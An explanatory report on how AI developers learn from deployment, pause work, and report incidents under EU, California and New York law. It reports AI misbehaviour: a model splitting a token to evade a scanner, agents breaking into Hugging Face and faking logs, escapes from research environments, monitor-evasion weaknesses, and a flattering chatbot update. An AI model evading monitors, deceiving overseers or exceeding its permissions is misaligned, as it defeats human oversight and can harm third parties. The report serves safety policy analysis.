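No one can say what share of unlisted risks safeguards catch in general, because that would require a representative sample of harms that nobody has described. Researchers can get a rough idea by leaving one known kind of harm out of the instructions for every filter and monitor, then checking whether any layer detects it. OpenAI's retrospective discovery of calculator hacking resembled such a trial, but it involved only one layer and a single, fairly common behaviour. A harm that people already know how to recognise may also be easier to detect than an unfamiliar one.

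The safeguards most likely to help are those that don't start from a list of expected risks, such as limits on an agent's permissions. User complaints, reviews of random samples and a small first release can reveal unexpected problems. These three can find problems in different places, but each depends on somebody recognising the harm. All three can miss the same harm if it looks like ordinary use or a popular new feature.

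## Acting on what monitoring finds, and harms that cannot be undone

User complaints, random samples and small first releases reveal a harm only after it has begun. A developer who relies on them to find unlisted risks accepts some harm in exchange for information. This can be reasonable if the early harm is acceptably small, somebody notices it in time, and the developer can reverse it.

### When a developer can learn from use

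If a harm occurs at a steady rate, the total before the developer stops it is roughly

harm = *h* × (*d* + *r*)

Here *h* is the harm per day, *d* is the detection delay in days, and *r* is the number of days between detection and an effective response.

A small first release lowers *h* but usually lengthens *d*. In a hypothetical example, people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and an update makes it fail seriously in one conversation in a million. Staff recognise the problem after ten cases and need a day to withdraw the update. If every user gets the update at once, the first ten cases occur in under three hours, and another 100 occur during the withdrawal. If only 1% of users get it, the first ten cases take ten days, but only one more occurs during the withdrawal. The total falls from 110 to 11, entirely because fewer cases occur during the withdrawal. A two-week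 trial would do little against a harm that takes six months to develop.

The flattering update to GPT-4o came close to meeting all three conditions. Staff recognised the problem after about three days and could restore the previous version in about one more day because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers. But the rollback could not reverse what users had done on the new version's advice, such as leaving a job.

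Nobody can roll back published weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone posted them publicly, and copies kept circulating after Meta asked websites to remove them. In such a case *r* has no upper limit, and the developer cannot monitor the copies.

Before publishing a model, a developer can learn something about how people will use it by offering it through its own service, or by publishing smaller versions and watching what people do with them. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November. But a small model is a poor guide to abilities that appear only in larger ones, and a developer cannot learn from a service with filters what people will do once they can remove the filters.

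A single catastrophic event fails the first condition. If a model helps someone release a pathogen that spreads from person to person, most of the harm may follow from that first release, however quickly the developer finds out. Ten years without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence that the risk is low, because by the same 95% standard as the 3/*n* rule, they would rule out only annual probabilities above about 26%.

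In this case, developers can learn from precursors, which are smaller events with the same cause as the large one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to get the answers to a test, but similar behaviour could do far more damage in a hospital's network. A precursor is useful only if it happens before the large event and people recognise that the same cause could lead to something worse.

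### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what to change. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

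To deal with this, Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes do little harm, are easy to detect and are quick to correct, which means keeping *h*, *d* and *r* small. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. A company follows his advice by keeping the previous version of a model ready on its servers.

Dependence on a chatbot can form quickly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some describing the loss of a companion, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI still had full technical control of GPT-4o, but its customers' reaction had made the model harder to withdraw.

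The evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe is similar, but it concerns policy. Waiting for evidence can leave people exposed. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that acting too early may also do harm by entrenching ineffective policies. Such policies can become as hard to remove as a harmful technology.

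The Carnegie report presents the dilemma as the reason for California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. The law lets companies decide how they manage risk but requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later. This applies learning from use to a whole industry, so it depends on the same conditions. Evidence that arrives after an irreversible harm can improve later laws, but it comes too late for the people harmed.

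### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment and explains the reasoning in the July 2026 account of its long-running model: "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". A developer should therefore start with limited access, watch closely, and keep the ability to pause or roll back. Each failure becomes a new test, and access expands only after the model and its safeguards have improved. OpenAI reports that when the model did better on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely once back in use, but it gives no figures.

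In one incident, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that grants access. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole string. The model told the user what it was doing and why. OpenAI took this as a reason to monitor whole sequences of actions.

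Zvi Mowshowitz drew a different lesson in thezvi. He accepts that raising ability gradually brings warnings before anything goes seriously wrong, and he praises OpenAI for pausing and publishing. But he objects that most of the new safeguards catch the model's attempts to get around restrictions without removing its tendency to try. He doubts that the main cause was the model forgetting its instructions, a problem OpenAI had addressed in training. He thinks the model's drive to finish the task overrode its instructions, and that more capable models will find new ways out after engineers close the present ones.

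He also points out that the known warnings are a biased sample. Most of the escapes people know about ended with the model openly reporting its finished work. A model that escaped for another reason, and had cause to hide it, might not appear in the record at all. If developers train against every failure they can see, they may end up with a model that fails only in ways they can't detect.

### The case for precaution

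Mowshowitz suggests that frequent incidents of this kind may mean the training run has failed and the developer should start again. He concedes that this standard currently looks unreasonably high.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if those systems show worrying abilities. They want developers to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, so that regulators do not have to prove a danger first. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, invokes the precautionary principle. It recommends building systems that explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of their own, as a safer alternative to autonomous agents.

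Under a strict version of precaution, a developer may not release a model until it has shown that no serious failure is possible. No finite test can show that, so the developer could never release a model. Some useful evidence also comes only from letting people use the model. And delay harms people who would have benefited from the model, for instance someone who would have used it to find and repair security holes.

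Supporters of both positions can accept all of this and still disagree about two questions of fact. The first is whether the failures developers see have the same causes as the ones they fear. If they do, fixing those causes would help protect against both. The second is whether models' failures will remain visible as the models become more capable.

OpenAI's experience after the Hugging Face attack offers some evidence on the first. The company took the hardest tasks from the hacking test and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it still solved some tasks legitimately. In another test, an automatic reviewer had just refused an action, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

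These results suggest that OpenAI changed the model's disposition as well as its monitors, which is what Mowshowitz asked for. They are not conclusive, because OpenAI designed the first test around an incident it already understood, and Astra may have recognised the tests. OpenAI has also acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors, so the trend on the second question favours the pessimists.

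A company can combine the two positions by setting a limit in advance. It releases models below the limit and learns from them, and stops when its tests can no longer rule out that a model has crossed it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, contains such a limit for hacking ability, and Astra tested that limit in August 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI had already suspended staff access to its long-running model when the Hugging Face attack led to a wider stop. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools with possible internet access in its research computing clusters. It then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest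 planned training run on hold until 28 August.

Fortune (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. The attack was only one of the reasons. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking ability, at which its framework called for a pause in development. Many training and testing jobs that used Astra stopped until they met stricter security requirements, although the model had played no part in the attack.

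The third pause followed the escape of 20 September. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models and resumed both on 1 October, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training and testing that summer.

OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not say how much the work cost. The only figure it gave is for monitoring, which continues after training resumes and uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and its release, and warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

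During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

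In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop profitable work and start it again. The two training pauses together lasted less than four weeks, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year, or stop while a rival kept going. Each followed an incident. The restrictions on Astra come closest to what advocates of precaution want, because a test result triggered them before the model had harmed anyone. But OpenAI itself set the limit, ran the tests and decided when the work could resume.

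### Learning across companies

A pause protects people only from the company that pauses, and another company may be about to make the same mistake. A public disclosure can prompt other companies to search their own records, as OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to do.

Gailmard and colleagues want to make such learning routine through adverse-event reporting, in which a government body collects reports of harm in a standard form. The system's designers have to decide which events count, who reports them and how soon, who may see the reports, and what penalties or protections apply. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by three of the same researchers, cites social media as a warning, because platforms had no duty to track harms systematically and policymakers therefore knew little about the effects on mental health until there was a crisis.

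Gailmard and colleagues compare American reporting schemes that handle incentives differently. Drug manufacturers must report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while doctors and patients may choose to. In aviation, NASA works with the regulator to collect voluntary reports of near misses. A pilot who admits a mistake gets some immunity from penalties such as having a flying certificate suspended. A similar scheme for AI might encourage an engineer to report an agent that left its isolated environment without doing any damage.

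Gailmard and colleagues recommend mandatory reports for a small set of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest, because a broad duty could overwhelm an agency with trivial cases. A list of severe events seems to have the familiar problem that officials cannot include a harm nobody has thought of. Drug regulators avoid part of this problem by defining a serious event by its outcome, such as death or permanent disability. A doctor can report that outcome without knowing how the drug caused it. But this approach works only for harms severe enough to qualify, and a near miss has no harmful outcome to report.

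Voluntary reporting schemes also miss most incidents. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. If publicity raises the share reported from 6% to 12%, the number of reports doubles even though the drug has become no more dangerous.

Reports work best for harms that are otherwise rare. In 1961 doctors connected thalidomide with severe limb defects because such defects were very rare without it. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose elderly patient has one has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a placebo-controlled trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks. Many of the harms people attribute to chatbots, such as depression and loneliness, are also common without AI, and a chatbot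 has no prescribing doctor to notice that a user is getting worse.

Health authorities therefore supplement reports with other evidence. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink searches medical records for conditions that become more frequent after vaccination, so it can detect a problem even if no doctor suspects the vaccine. An equivalent for AI would need to link records of use with records of harm.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *Position* (2024), call on governments to combine three kinds of information: how companies integrate and use models, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and wider impacts follow. An invented example shows why none of these is enough alone. Teachers report 40 cases in which an AI tutor gave dangerous advice. That is one report per 50,000 pupils if 2 million use the tutor, but one per 500 if only 20,000 do. If the model inside the tutor also runs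 in 30 other products, regulators need to know which ones to check. The model's developer may know which products use it, the tutoring company knows how many pupils it has, and only the teachers saw the harm.

### What the laws require

By the end of 2026, the European Union and California legally required developers of advanced models to report some incidents, and New York's law was about to take effect.

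| Rules | In force from | What developers report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | August 2025 | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
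| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours |

The European duty applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Act requires reports "without undue delay". The deadlines in the table come from the July 2025 Code of Practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply. Meta declined to sign. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. It is unclear how far the duty covers unreleased models, because the Act's definition leaves out some of them.

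SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold, and places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Unlike the European definition, it expressly covers internal use. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes the portal for submitting these summaries, which the public can also use to report critical safety incidents.

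The definition of such an incident is narrow. The National Law Review summarises it as covering unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. An analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

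The Hugging Face attack apparently fell below this bar. A Cal OES official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Institute for Law & AI considers it far from clear whether the attack triggered the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois, which has a similar law. The doubt may come from the deception clause. The agents faked parts of their own activity logs, but the clause covers deception only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

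If the official was right, a law meant to produce evidence about AI risk did not entitle the state to some of the year's most instructive evidence. People learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

Two proposals to widen the law followed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI already does much of this, so the rule would cost it less than it would cost a rival that had to build the monitors first. Then, on 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new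 AI safety plans* (2026), he also wanted proposals for outside evaluators at AI companies and independent checks of their safety frameworks.

A wider definition will be hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. A definition that covered every workaround an AI agent tries would swamp the agency with harmless cases.

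People outside the state government and the companies cannot yet judge how well SB 53 works, because they don't know how many reports developers have filed. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) says Cal OES will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune reports that OpenAI disputes this and that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

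All of these deadlines are too long for a report to help stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, much of which took 13 hours. A report can only help another company avoid the same mistake, or help officials recognise a precursor. For irreversible harms, the most valuable reports would therefore be about near misses, but California's law mostly lets companies decide whether to report them.
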